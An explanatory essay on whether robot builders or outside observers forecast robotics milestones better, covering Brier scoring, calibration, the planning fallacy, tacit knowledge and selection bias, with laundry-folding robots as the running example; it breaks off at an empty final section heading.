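# How well do people who build robots predict robotics timelines?

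## What is being compared, and how a timeline forecast is scored

A timeline forecast predicts when a stated technical result will be achieved. It may give a single date, a range of dates, or the probability of success by a given date. Forecasts cover driverless taxis, warehouse robots and machines that do housework. The forecasters include engineers who build robots, academics in neighbouring fields, analysts, journalists and enthusiasts, and they often disagree by a decade or more.

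Suppose a roboticist predicts that a useful household robot is fifteen years away, and a well-read outsider who has never worked on one predicts five. The roboticist has spent years watching robots fail to hold on to objects. The outsider has followed every company in the field and has no product or career that depends on the answer. Both have good reasons to be believed, and their credentials alone can't settle who is right. A track record could, but only if it is clear who the two people are, exactly what each predicted, and how to score their predictions.

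### Builders, adjacent experts and observers

A *builder* has built and tested a working system of the kind being forecast. An *adjacent expert* is a researcher or engineer in a related field who has not built that kind of system, such as a machine learning researcher asked about robots. An *observer* knows the technology from reading, watching or analysis. A *generalist forecaster* is an observer with a measured record of accurate forecasts across many subjects, usually from a forecasting tournament, where many people answer the same questions and the organisers score their answers. A *superforecaster* is a generalist forecaster whom the organisers named a top performer.

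The labels depend on the question as well as the person. An engineer who has shipped robot vacuum cleaners counts as a builder when the question is about robot vacuum cleaners. When the question is when a robot will fold shirts, she falls somewhere between builder and adjacent expert, because she knows how machines hold up in real homes but has never built a robot that handles cloth.

In most published studies, the "experts" work in fields close to robotics and don't necessarily build robots. This is largely because surveys need a list of people to contact, and conference proceedings list authors, while nobody keeps a register of people who have made a robot work. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, wrote to everyone who had published at two machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. They asked, among other things, when a machine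 would be able to fold laundry. Some of the 352 may have built robots, but the paper breaks down answers by things like region, seniority and citation count, so readers can't separate out the builders' answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) cautions that the respondents to its much larger survey are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". Many of them are not experts in robots either.

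### Ranking tasks, dating a demonstration, dating a product

Someone can be good at one part of forecasting and poor at the rest. The most basic skill is ranking tasks by difficulty, without predicting dates. An article on interest.co.nz about the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games explains why a pile of washing is harder for a robot than a sprint, even though the sprint looks more impressive to most people. A running track is predictable, whereas a shirt may be inside out with one sleeve under another garment, and lifting one corner moves all the rest. Tasks can also be easier than they look. The roboticist Benjie Holson, who set a series of household challenges for robots in 2025, warned in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* that basic laundry folding happens to suit present techniques, so a robot that folds well may still be hopeless at other chores.

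A forecaster who predicts the date of a demonstration, and not just the order in which demonstrations will happen, has to guess how many teams will try, how much money they will have and whether a new method will appear. The date of a product launch, or of wide deployment, also depends on reliability, price, safety, manufacturing and demand. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson gives the example of Waymo, the driverless taxi company, which had cars on the road in 2009 but could not sell him a ride until 2024.

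It helps to assign every forecast to a stage: laboratory demonstration, reliable prototype, product on sale, or wide deployment. If someone had predicted in 2016 that "robots will fold laundry by the end of 2025", whether they were right would depend on which stage they meant.

The forecast was right if a laboratory demonstration counts, and in a sense it was already true in 2016. In April 2010, a team at Berkeley had a robot folding towels it had never seen before (Ness, 2010). According to the team's figures, published in IEEE Spectrum, the robot succeeded in all 50 trials with single towels and also folded a pile of five.

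At the prototype stage, how well robots fold laundry depends on the items. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, reviewed the evidence up to February 2026. Dyna Robotics' robots folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of the work passed the quality check. Ordinary clothes were harder. Another company, Physical Intelligence, reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. Rivière and Denain rated basic laundry as "validated in lab", the middle step of a five-step scale that runs from early research to production deployment.

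It was wrong as a forecast of a household product. According to the same review, no company had commercially deployed a robot for the full range of basic clothing by February 2026. That month, the start-up Weave Robotics was taking pre-orders for a laundry-folding machine that still needed remote human help. Weave opened pre-orders for a successor at $7,999 in July, as PYMNTS's *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026) reported, but wide deployment has not begun.

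So one sentence with one date can be scored in at least three ways. Some forecasters avoid this problem by giving each stage its own date. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a founder of a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, did this in 2018 for a robot that can get around just about any American home. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* restates his forecast as a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035.

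### Calibration, bias and the Brier score

*Calibration* is how closely the probabilities a forecaster states match how often the events happen. If she is well calibrated, about 70% of the events she gives a 70% chance will happen.

A common way to be badly calibrated about technology is to lean consistently in one direction. A forecaster biased towards early dates gives probabilities that are too high for any given deadline, while one biased towards late dates gives probabilities that are too low. Holson's forecast for his challenges is a small example of predicting too late. Robots completed nearly all of the first set within three months, which Holson reckoned in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* was about a year and three months faster than he had expected. The same person can predict demonstrations too late and products too early.

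A single forecast is almost no evidence of calibration. In 2016, Grace and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers, who gave a 50% chance that a robot would fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" within 5.6 years, or by roughly the start of 2022. Rivière and Denain found that in February 2026 the robots of Physical Intelligence and Figure, a maker of humanoids, still took about five times as long as a person to fold simple items. But even a perfectly calibrated forecaster misses half of the dates to which she gives a 50% chance, so it takes dozens of forecasts to distinguish bad judgement from bad luck.

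To put a single number on a set of forecasts, researchers often use the *Brier score*. It comes from meteorology, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, took up a dispute over how to grade weather forecasts that had already run for more than fifty years. The score is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

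Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, with 0 being perfect, and answering 50% to everything gives 0.25. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. An 80% forecast adds 0.04 to the sum if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

An invented example shows what the score can hide. For each of four chores, Ana and Ben both give a probability that, by the end of 2030, a robot will do the chore in a home it has never seen, succeeding nine times out of ten. The arithmetic is the same whichever of them builds robots.

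| Chore, by the end of 2030 | Ana | Ben | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a basket of clothes | 95% | 60% | Happened |
| Make a bed | 90% | 40% | Happened |
| Cook a pasta dish | 80% | 50% | Did not happen |
| Help a frail person out of bed | 75% | 50% | Did not happen |

Ana has the better order. There are four ways to pair a chore that robots mastered with one that they did not, and in all four she gave the higher probability to the right one. Ben managed two out of four, which is what a coin would do. But Ana's probabilities average 85% when only half the events happened, a strong bias towards early dates, while Ben's average 50%. (An average is a crude test of calibration, though with four events no finer one is possible.) Their Brier scores are

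$$B_{\text{Ana}} = \frac{0.05^2 + 0.10^2 + 0.80^2 + 0.75^2}{4} \approx 0.304$$

$$B_{\text{Ben}} = \frac{0.40^2 + 0.60^2 + 0.50^2 + 0.50^2}{4} = 0.255$$

Ben wins, although he knows less about which chores are hard, and both of them lose to the person who says 50% every time.

Ana's forecasts are still more useful than Ben's to someone who knows how much she overestimates. Subtracting 35 percentage points from each of her answers gives 60%, 55%, 45% and 40%, for a score of 0.181. No such shift can fix Ben's forecasts, because moving all his numbers up or down leaves the chores in the same order. But the 35 points were chosen in hindsight. Subtracting them will help next time only if Ana overestimates by about the same amount again, and it takes a longer record to establish that.

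Four events are also far too few to tell whether Ana or Ben is the better forecaster. If a robot had learned to cook pasta in time, Ana's score would have been about 0.154 and Ben's would have stayed at 0.255.

### Inside view, outside view and reference class

A forecaster who takes the *inside view* works from the details of the case. For a household robot, she might list the unsolved problems and estimate how long each will take to solve. For example, touch sensors are still expensive and delicate, a trained system can fail when the table or lighting changes, and a falling humanoid can hurt someone. A forecaster who takes the *outside view* sets most of those details aside and asks how long similar things took in the past. Those past cases are the *reference class*.

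A builder has more information for the inside view than anyone else. The outside view needs only a record of past projects, which an observer can look up. This is the main reason to think an observer's forecasts might compete with a builder's.

Choosing the reference class is hard. By Holson's dates, Waymo took fifteen years to go from driving on the road to offering a ride he could buy. If household robots take as long, counting from Berkeley's towel-folding robot in 2010 gives an arrival date of 2025, and counting from the clothes-folding humanoid that Figure showed in August 2025 gives 2040. The fifteen-year figure is also open to argument. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk about a self-driving car on a freeway outside Munich, and counting from then makes the wait thirty-seven years. From cases like this he draws the general rule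 that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, after which software typically takes twenty or more years to spread and hardware takes longer.

A reader of that essay objected that the cycles may be getting shorter. Brooks answered that people had thought the same about every technology on his list. That is a good reason to be suspicious of the objection, but it doesn't show that the objection is always wrong. Holson used to think home robots were at least fifteen years away, but after seeing the results of his challenges he told Scientific American "at least six". He changed his estimate partly because robots turned a key and spread peanut butter using only cameras, when he had assumed both tasks would require a sense of force. No table of past technologies contains that detail. It is still unknown whether the discovery justified lowering his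 estimate by nine years.

### Why so few forecasts get a score

Much of the difficulty in scoring a forecast comes from its wording. Brooks told Econlib's interviewer about a news story announcing that driverless cars had arrived in Tokyo. The car was a taxi that made four round trips a day on one fixed route, with a person in the driver's seat. Futurism's *Existential Choring* reproduces Figure's August 2025 claim to have "the first humanoid robot that can fold laundry autonomously". That claim depends heavily on the word "humanoid", since the Berkeley robot had folded towels autonomously fifteen years before. Someone who had predicted autonomous laundry folding by 2015 could claim to have been right, and a sceptic could reply that folding towels is not the same as folding a load of laundry.

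Careful wording can make a forecast harder to score. Grace and colleagues told their respondents to count a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in under a year if it chose to. This separates technical progress from commercial interest, but it also means that a milestone can be reached without anyone building anything, in which case there is no public event to check.

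Long horizons further reduce the number of forecasts that can be scored. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which sixteen machine learning researchers gave a median probability of 55% to robots folding laundry within ten years, a forecast that is not due until 2029. The terms used in a forecast can also change meaning over such long periods. When Brooks made his predictions in 2018, "flying car" meant a vehicle that could both drive on a road and fly. By 2026, people were using the term for electric helicopters with no wheels.

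The last obstacle is *resolution*, which means deciding, under stated criteria, whether an event has happened. Weave's first machine, the Isaac 0, would be hard to judge because it could count as a household product or as a trial with paying participants. New Atlas' *This robot can fold your laundry* describes it as available for pre-order and labelled an "early-release prototype". It folds T-shirts and shorts by itself but needs a remote operator for trousers and pillowcases.

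Forecasters who score their own predictions face this choice repeatedly. Brooks predicted that driverless taxis, meaning taxis that operate without human help, would not reach fifty big American cities before 2028. He has since decided to count services whose remote staff can step in, which is to his credit because it makes his prediction easier to refute. But he still judges his own forecast, and he marked it correct about eighteen months before it fell due. His "no earlier than" format is also lenient, since only an early arrival can refute it. He now calls his dates for people on Mars "wildly optimistic" but still expects to record them as not wrong. Readers also cannot calculate a Brier score from such a date without guessing the probability behind it, because "no earlier than 2030" might mean a 2% chance of an earlier arrival, or 30%.

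## Why building systems could improve an estimate, and why it could distort it

Few forecasts have been scored, so people who trust a builder's dates usually appeal to her experience. Experience does greatly improve some judgements. A nurse who has looked after hundreds of sick babies notices things that a new nurse misses. But decades of experience do little to improve stockbrokers' stock picks. Psychologists can explain the difference fairly well, and their explanation suggests that builders should be good at some parts of a timeline forecast and no better than anyone else at others.

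### When experience turns into judgement

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying how intuition fails, while Gary Klein studied people whose intuition worked, such as the commanders of fire crews. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment has to be regular enough that some cues reliably go with what happens next, and the person has to be able to learn those cues through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". For example, a burning building probably gives signs before it collapses, and a commander who has been to many fires can learn them. A share price gives no such signs, because it would already reflect any public information that predicted it.

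The psychologist James Shanteau had reached a similar view earlier in *Competence in experts* (1992), where he argued that researchers disagreed about experts because they had studied different jobs. Those who found flawed decisions had mostly studied work like clinical psychology, while those who found impressive skill had studied fields like physics. He found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, and poor performance among court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they did some parts of their jobs well and others badly.

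Robin Hogarth, another psychologist, added that feedback can mislead. He calls an environment "kind" if it gives accurate feedback and "wicked" if the feedback is missing or biased. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) repeats his example of a kind environment, that of a meteorologist, who knows how weather systems develop and has plenty of current data. Kahneman and Klein retell his example of a wicked one, in which an early twentieth-century physician had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he infected the patients and his hunches came true.

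A builder works in something close to a kind environment. If a gripper keeps dropping a cup, she changes the finger pads, tries again and knows within minutes whether it helped. The table compares that task with predicting when a robotics milestone will be reached, using some of the properties that Shanteau linked to good performance.

| Property that favours good judgement | Debugging a gripper | Dating a milestone |
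|---|---|---|
| The task repeats | The same grasp, many times a day | Each milestone arrives once |
| Feedback is available | Within minutes | Often after ten years or more |
| Conditions stay still | The hand and the cup stay the same until she changes them | Methods, budgets and the number of teams all change |
| The decision is about things, not behaviour | Fingers, motors and cups | Partly machines, partly what investors, rivals and customers will do |
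| Objective analysis is possible | The cup falls or it doesn't | People may argue over whether the event happened |
| The problem splits into parts | She can test sensor, motor and software separately | She can list the problems she knows about |

Engineers get far more feedback on their robots than on their long-term forecasts. An engineer who tries one grasp every five minutes gets 96 results in an eight-hour day, or about 20,000 in a working year. If she makes one ten-year forecast every year of a thirty-year career, she gets her first result after a decade and about twenty by the time she retires.

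Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, applied Shanteau's list to forecasts of human-level AI and found that only one property, the expectation of some errors, clearly favoured the forecasters. Most robotics milestones are easier to forecast. In 2012 robots had already folded towels and forecasters could watch them improve, but nobody had seen anything like a human-level AI. A builder can also make forecasting easier by splitting the problem up and predicting results due next month. Armstrong and Sotala recommend this, and complain that many AI forecasters relied on their feelings instead.

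A robotics forecast can also help bring about what it predicts, as the physician's hunches did, though with less harm. If a respected roboticist says that robots are twenty years from handling cloth, students may choose other topics and funders may look elsewhere. The long wait that follows will then seem to confirm her forecast.

### Good at the gripper, asked about the decade

Kahneman and Klein think it is normal for a professional to have real skill at some tasks and none at others, which they call "fractionated expertise". Auditors may be good with hard data such as unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail.

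Builders can carry confidence from one task over to another. Kahneman is particularly interested in professionals who get plenty of good feedback on their short-term judgements, but whose feedback on long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". A roboticist may be right every day about when a robot's fingers will slip, then feel just as sure when a journalist asks her to forecast a robotics milestone. Kahneman and Klein warn that feeling sure is a poor guide to being right.

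Klein is more hopeful about engineers. In his experience, engineers, weather forecasters and logistics specialists typically resist requests to judge matters outside their competence, perhaps partly because overconfidence in those jobs carries personal risk. But this is an impression from years of fieldwork, and he was not describing roboticists invited to talk about the future.

It also isn't obvious how regular progress in robotics is. Kahneman and Klein regard long-term political forecasting as impossible because the events are too complex. Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between "grind" and "insight" is more useful for technology. Grind is work that can be completed with enough effort and money. People estimate how long it will take fairly well, except on their own projects, which they tend to underestimate (the planning fallacy). Insight is an idea that nobody has had yet, so its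 timing is harder to predict. Mathematicians, for example, rarely try to say when someone will prove a famous conjecture.

Turning a reliable prototype into a product seems to be mostly a matter of finding and fixing a long list of faults, while a first demonstration may depend on a new idea. A builder's experience should therefore help more with predicting the later stages, if she is right that they need no new idea. It helps less with predicting price and demand.

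### What builders know that papers leave out

The best argument for trusting builders' estimates is that builders know things nobody has written down. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't explain how.

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser. He reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that no laboratory succeeded by working from written sources alone, or by talking to a go-between who had never built one of the lasers. The successful laboratories had all been in personal contact with people who had a working laser.

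Much of what a robot builder learns is probably of this kind, such as which cable will wear out first or how a motor behaves when it gets hot. She also sees the failures that happen off camera. Suppose a robot fails at a task with probability $p$ on each try, independently. The chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$, and this falls to 5% when

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The Berkeley robot folded fifty single towels out of fifty, which makes $p$ about 6%. A robot that fails on one towel in seventeen still has a 5% chance of a perfect run of fifty. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 tries takes about 30,000 tries without a failure. An observer can do this arithmetic as easily as a builder, but he can't tell from a video what the rare failures are, or whether they have one cause or hundreds.

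Builders also learned early that tasks people find easy may be hard for a machine. In the 1970s Hans Moravec worked on the Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot with a camera, which in 1979 took about five hours to cross a room full of chairs. In *Mind Children* (1988) he wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". He attributed this contrast, now known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and the brain has large, highly refined regions for both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people are not especially good at it and find it hard work.

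This knowledge has two limits when it comes to timelines. First, Moravec's paradox helps rank tasks by difficulty but gives no dates, although Moravec offered dates of his own. A builder who relied on it could, like Ana in the earlier example, put the chores in the right order but set every probability too high. Second, once someone has written a lesson down, readers can learn it too. Anyone who follows robotics today has heard that chess is easier for a machine than clearing a table.

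Interviews can sometimes draw out even tacit knowledge. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first couldn't say how. Researchers took them through specific cases in detail and identified a set of cues. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. New nurses now learn those cues in a training programme. If the same method worked with roboticists, a careful interviewer might learn much of what a builder knows about difficulty.

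### Can an observer learn enough by talking?

Collins, whose laser study is good evidence for tacit knowledge, later made the best case for the well-informed observer. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), he and Robert Evans distinguished *contributory expertise*, the ability to do a field's work, from *interactional expertise*, the ability to talk about that work as its practitioners do. People gain interactional expertise through years of conversation with practitioners, and they can have it without ever doing the work themselves.

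Collins, who had studied gravitational-wave physicists for about thirty years, used himself as the test case. He and a physicist from the field each answered seven questions about the field, and nine other gravitational-wave researchers read both sets of answers without knowing who wrote which. Nature reported in 2006 that seven of the nine couldn't decide which was the physicist, and the other two chose Collins.

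That comparison involved only one observer and one practitioner, and the questions were about physics rather than when a detector would succeed. Still, it weakens the claim that only someone who has built a thing can judge it. The laser study is consistent with this, because those laboratories had to make a laser work, whereas a forecaster only has to judge how far other people are from making one work. Nobody knows how much of a builder's hands-on knowledge that judgment requires.

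However, the argument covers fewer observers than it might seem to. Collins and Evans rank knowledge from reading technical papers below interactional expertise, because papers don't show which results the field takes seriously and which it ignores. An analyst who spends every week in robotics laboratories might have interactional expertise, but watching every video a company has released is not enough to gain it.

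### The certainty trough

If builders see more failures than anyone else, they might also be less sure of themselves. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found something like this among people who worked on nuclear missiles. He drew on 140 interviews with guidance and navigation technologists, military officers and defence officials. One question was how accurately a missile would hit its target, given that nobody could test it under the conditions of a nuclear war.

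The engineers most closely involved in producing the missile accuracy figures knew how many assumptions had gone into them and had doubts about them. People who used the figures but hadn't produced them, and who were committed to the missile programme, were much more confident. People who were hostile to the programme, or who backed a rival such as the bomber, were more doubtful than these users. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the work therefore dips in the middle, and MacKenzie named this dip the *certainty trough*.

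In robotics, the engineers who test a robot would be on the uncertain side of the trough. The company's sales staff and investors would be at the bottom, where uncertainty is lowest, perhaps along with a chief executive who no longer works on the robots. Newspapers tend to call all of them roboticists. If MacKenzie is right, a robotics company's confidence in a date may depend more on the speaker's job than on the state of the robot.

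The evidence for the trough is suggestive at best. MacKenzie's *The Certainty Trough* (1998) presents the curve as a schematic pattern that several pieces of research suggest, rather than a plot of measured data. The curve also concerns how well an existing machine works, not when a future one will arrive. At least one case fits the trough poorly. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen spent time with climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists around them, and argued in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005) that modellers were sometimes worse than users at seeing the faults in their own models. She also found it hard to separate producers from users, because many people were both. A roboticist who builds on another laboratory's software is also both.

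### Optimists choose the field

Experience building robots might improve people's judgement, but builders might still give dates that are too early, because people rarely choose to spend their careers on a machine they expect to arrive after they retire.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that a household robot is really 20 years away, and that equal numbers of people guess 10, 20 and 30 years. The guesses average 20, so the population as a whole has no bias. Now suppose that only people who guess 20 or less go into robotics:

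$$\frac{10 + 20 + 30}{3} = 20 \qquad\qquad \frac{10 + 20}{2} = 15$$

The field's average forecast is five years too early, even though nobody in it reasoned badly, lied, or changed their mind because they joined.

Builders can know more than other people and still lean early. Suppose working in the field halves each builder's error, so that those who guessed 10 years now say 15 and those who guessed 20, the correct answer, don't change. The builders now average 17.5, which is still too early, while the original population's average was exactly right. But individual builders are off by an average of 2.5 years, compared with 6.7 for individuals in the original population. So it would be better to ask one builder than one person picked at random, and better still to average the whole population's guesses.

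The evidence for such selection comes from AI, not robotics. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, compares public predictions of human-level AI by different groups. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, collected the predictions. Researchers working directly on artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-like abilities) gave a median date about two decades earlier than other AI researchers, who in turn gave earlier dates than a mixed group of people outside the field.

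This pattern could arise because optimists join the field, or because the people closest to the problem know that it is easier than it looks. AI Impacts concedes that the second explanation is hard to rule out. The samples were also tiny, with 13 statements from general-intelligence researchers since 2000, 16 from other AI researchers, and 6 each from futurists and everyone else. The futurists, who are observers, gave slightly earlier dates than any other group. They chose their subject too, so selection is no reason to prefer their estimates to a builder's.

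Armstrong and Sotala used an earlier version of the same collection to claim that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions. That claim should be dropped because Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a mistake in building and reading a spreadsheet, and reported that Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Even a correct finding would have been weak evidence against expertise, because non-experts may get their dates from experts, as AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) points out.

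### Which forecasts reach the public

Even if builders as a group had no bias, the forecasts that people hear might be biased toward early dates. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons. Someone who expects a machine in ten years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and a publisher has more reason to print the shorter prediction. People who expect a late date are also less likely to mention it. For example, if ten authors each write a book about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century, those who expect it before 2050 will mention it and the rest will write about something else.

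AI Impacts very roughly estimates that public statements predict human-level AI less than a decade earlier than survey answers do. That estimate doesn't isolate the effect of financial incentives. A founder who tells investors that his robot needs fifteen years will probably lose funding to one who says three, and grant committees may also favor shorter timelines.

### Knowledge that goes out of date

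The remaining distortion can make builders too pessimistic, because they judge difficulty by the methods they have used. A builder who has spent ten years manually programming robot hands knows precisely why that approach can't handle a crumpled shirt, and may assume that other approaches can't either. Holson made this kind of mistake about force sensing, which made his predicted date too late.

Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper where the heat shielding on the structural supports had unexpectedly been damaged. Years of fighting ordinary fires had given them no chance to learn how such a building behaves. A new method can likewise leave a roboticist without relevant experience. An adjacent expert who knows the method may see the change coming sooner, but is also more likely to underestimate what else can go wrong with a robot.

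### What to look for in the evidence

Several of these influences could operate at once, but each would leave a different mark on a set of forecasts.

| If this influence is strong | The evidence should show |
|---|---|
| Fast, clear feedback | Builders beat observers on questions that come due within months, and the lead shrinks or vanishes over ten years |
| Tacit knowledge | Builders rank tasks by difficulty better than observers do, and are better at judging how far a demonstration is from a reliable prototype |
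| Interactional expertise | Observers who spend years among builders do as well as builders, and people who only read do worse |
| The certainty trough | Builders give wider ranges than the executives and investors who back the same machine |
| Selection of optimists | Builders' dates are too early on average, and newcomers to the field already lean early before they have built anything |
| Publication and funding | The same people give earlier dates on stage than in an anonymous survey |
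| Attachment to current methods | Builders' dates are too late when a new method arrives, and adjacent experts who know the method do better |

If builders predict dates that are too early, the cause could be selection or the planning fallacy. One way to separate the two is to ask builders about other people's projects. The planning fallacy should mostly disappear, but builders who joined the field because they expected quick progress should still predict dates that are too early.

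Opposite errors can also cancel out in a survey's average. If half the builders predict a date ten years too early because they are optimists, and the other half predict one ten years too late because they are thinking of old methods, the average will be correct even though every builder is wrong by a decade.

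## Experiments on judging how long or how hard a task will be

Psychologists have used students to compare forecasts of one's own work with forecasts of other people's. In related experiments, they tested whether people who have mastered a skill know how long beginners need, and whether watching a skill teaches people how hard it is. None of this work involved robots, but experimenters can separate factors that occur together in a robotics career, such as knowing a task well and wanting it to go well.

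### Predicting one's own work

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979. They used the term for a specific kind of optimism, in which a person feels sure that her current project will go to plan even though she knows that most similar projects have run late.

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing an honours thesis and asked when each would hand it in. The 33 who finished had predicted an average of 34 days and took an average of 56. The other four still hadn't finished two semesters later. The students also gave a date for the case in which everything went as badly as it could, and fewer than half of them finished by that date.

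Smaller jobs also ran late, including lab reports, essays and bicycle repairs. The averages below exclude projects that students did not finish during the study, so they understate the delays.

| Task | Average prediction | Average time taken | Finished by the predicted date | How sure the students were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 days | 55.5 days | 30% | Not asked |
| Coursework | 5.8 days | 10.7 days | 37% | 74% |
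| Jobs outside university | 5.0 days | 9.2 days | 43% | 70% |
| School project, thinking aloud | 6.0 days | 7.1 days | 44% | 84% |

The last two columns show that the students were badly calibrated. Some students predicting their coursework knew that the researchers would check their accuracy, but they were just as optimistic as the rest. Later researchers have found the same bias in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks, according to *Backward planning*, a paper on ways to reduce it.

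The predictions were still very informative. For the theses, the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. Students who expected to take longer usually did, so their predictions, like Ana's in the earlier example, got the order fairly right but tended to be too early.

### What people think about while predicting

To find out where the optimism came from, Buehler and colleagues had 78 students say every thought aloud as they predicted when they would finish a school project. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were about plans for getting the work done, and 3% were about what might go wrong. Only 7% were about past experience, and most of those were memories of finishing on time.

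When the researchers asked, most of the students could recall missing a predicted date, but they tended to attribute it to something temporary and specific to that project. They explained a friend's lateness less forgivingly. Buehler and colleagues give the example of an academic who blames an unproductive weekend on a visit from the in-laws, and who takes home another full briefcase of work this weekend because the in-laws are away.

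Reminding people how they handled past tasks does little by itself to make their predictions less optimistic. In another experiment, 123 students had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour, and the computer logged when they finished. Before predicting when they would finish, one group described how they had handled similar assignments. They said they typically finished about a day before the deadline, but their predictions were as optimistic as those of students who had no reminder.

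A third group also had to work out when they would finish if they followed their usual habits, and write a plausible story in which they finished on that date. This group predicted 7.0 days on average and took 7.0 days. This removed the average bias, but individual predictions were still off by an average of 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 for students with no reminder. Some students had become too pessimistic, and their errors cancelled out those of students who were still too optimistic.

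The students would also have predicted badly if they had assumed this assignment would go like their past ones, because even a person's own history can be the wrong reference class. Most of them finished it several days before the deadline, much earlier than they remembered finishing others.

### Predicting someone else's work

Psychologists call the person doing a task the "actor" and an outsider judging it the "observer". An observer may know nothing about the subject. Buehler and colleagues recruited another 123 students as observers and gave each a file on one of the 41 students who had done the tutorial without a reminder. The file contained the deadline and the actor's own prediction, along with the actor's plans, the actor's record on past assignments, or both.

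| | Actors | Observers |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 5.5 days | 8.5 days |
| Average time the actors took | 6.8 days | 6.8 days |
| Average bias | 1.3 days too early | 1.7 days too late |
| Average size of a miss | 1.8 days | 2.7 days |

The observers were less optimistic but no more accurate. Their errors were larger on average, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. They were about as good as the actors at telling who would finish early and who would finish late.

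Almost half of the observers mentioned the actor's past record, but only one of the 41 actors did. Observers were also about four times as likely as actors to think of possible obstacles. Knowing the record can't fully explain why observers predicted later dates, because observers who saw only the actor's plans still predicted a later date than the actor had.

The observers' forecasts were not independent of the actors'. Every observer had seen the actor's prediction, and the observers tended to predict later dates when the actor had predicted a later one. To a large extent, they took the actor's date and moved it later. The average of the two groups' predictions, 7.0 days, is very close to the true figure only because the groups happened to err by about the same amount in opposite directions.

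### Experts predicting for beginners

These actors and observers were all students, so comparing them doesn't show how expertise affects predictions. Pamela Hinds tested that in 1999 by asking expert, intermediate and novice users of mobile phones to predict how long beginners would need to learn tasks such as saving and deleting a voicemail. According to OpenSesame, an online-course company, the more expert people were, the more they underestimated the time beginners would need.

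Hinds tried to correct the experts' estimates by asking them to think back to when they were learning and by giving them a list of problems that beginners commonly have, but neither helped. The experts broke the task into as many steps as the beginners did, so they hadn't forgotten any steps. They seem to have misjudged how hard each step would be to learn.

This is probably because practice turns decisions into habits. An expert presses the right key without having to choose it, so she doesn't run into difficulties that she could remember later. Someone who learned last month may still remember which menu confused him. Unlike a complete novice, he knows what the task involves and where people get stuck. His advantage may begin only after some practice. Immediately after a clumsy first attempt, people tend to underestimate how quickly they will improve. Consumer researchers call this the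 all-thumbs effect.

Factual knowledge causes a similar problem. *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* reports, from four experiments with trivia questions, that what people know distorts their estimates of what others know, and that warning them doesn't reduce the distortion. But specialists in physics teaching are fairly accurate about which introductory mechanics problems students will find hard, although their own knowledge seems to mislead them on some types of question.

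For household robots, it isn't obvious who suffers from the curse of expertise. Nearly every adult is an expert at picking up a cup or turning a shirt the right way out, and the robot is the beginner. Readers who do these things without thinking resemble Hinds's expert phone users, while a builder has watched a machine get stuck at each step. The comparison is only an analogy, because Hinds's beginners were people and a robot doesn't learn as a person does. Builders may suffer from the curse when they estimate something else, such as how long a new team would need to reproduce what their own laboratory does every day.

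### Watching without doing

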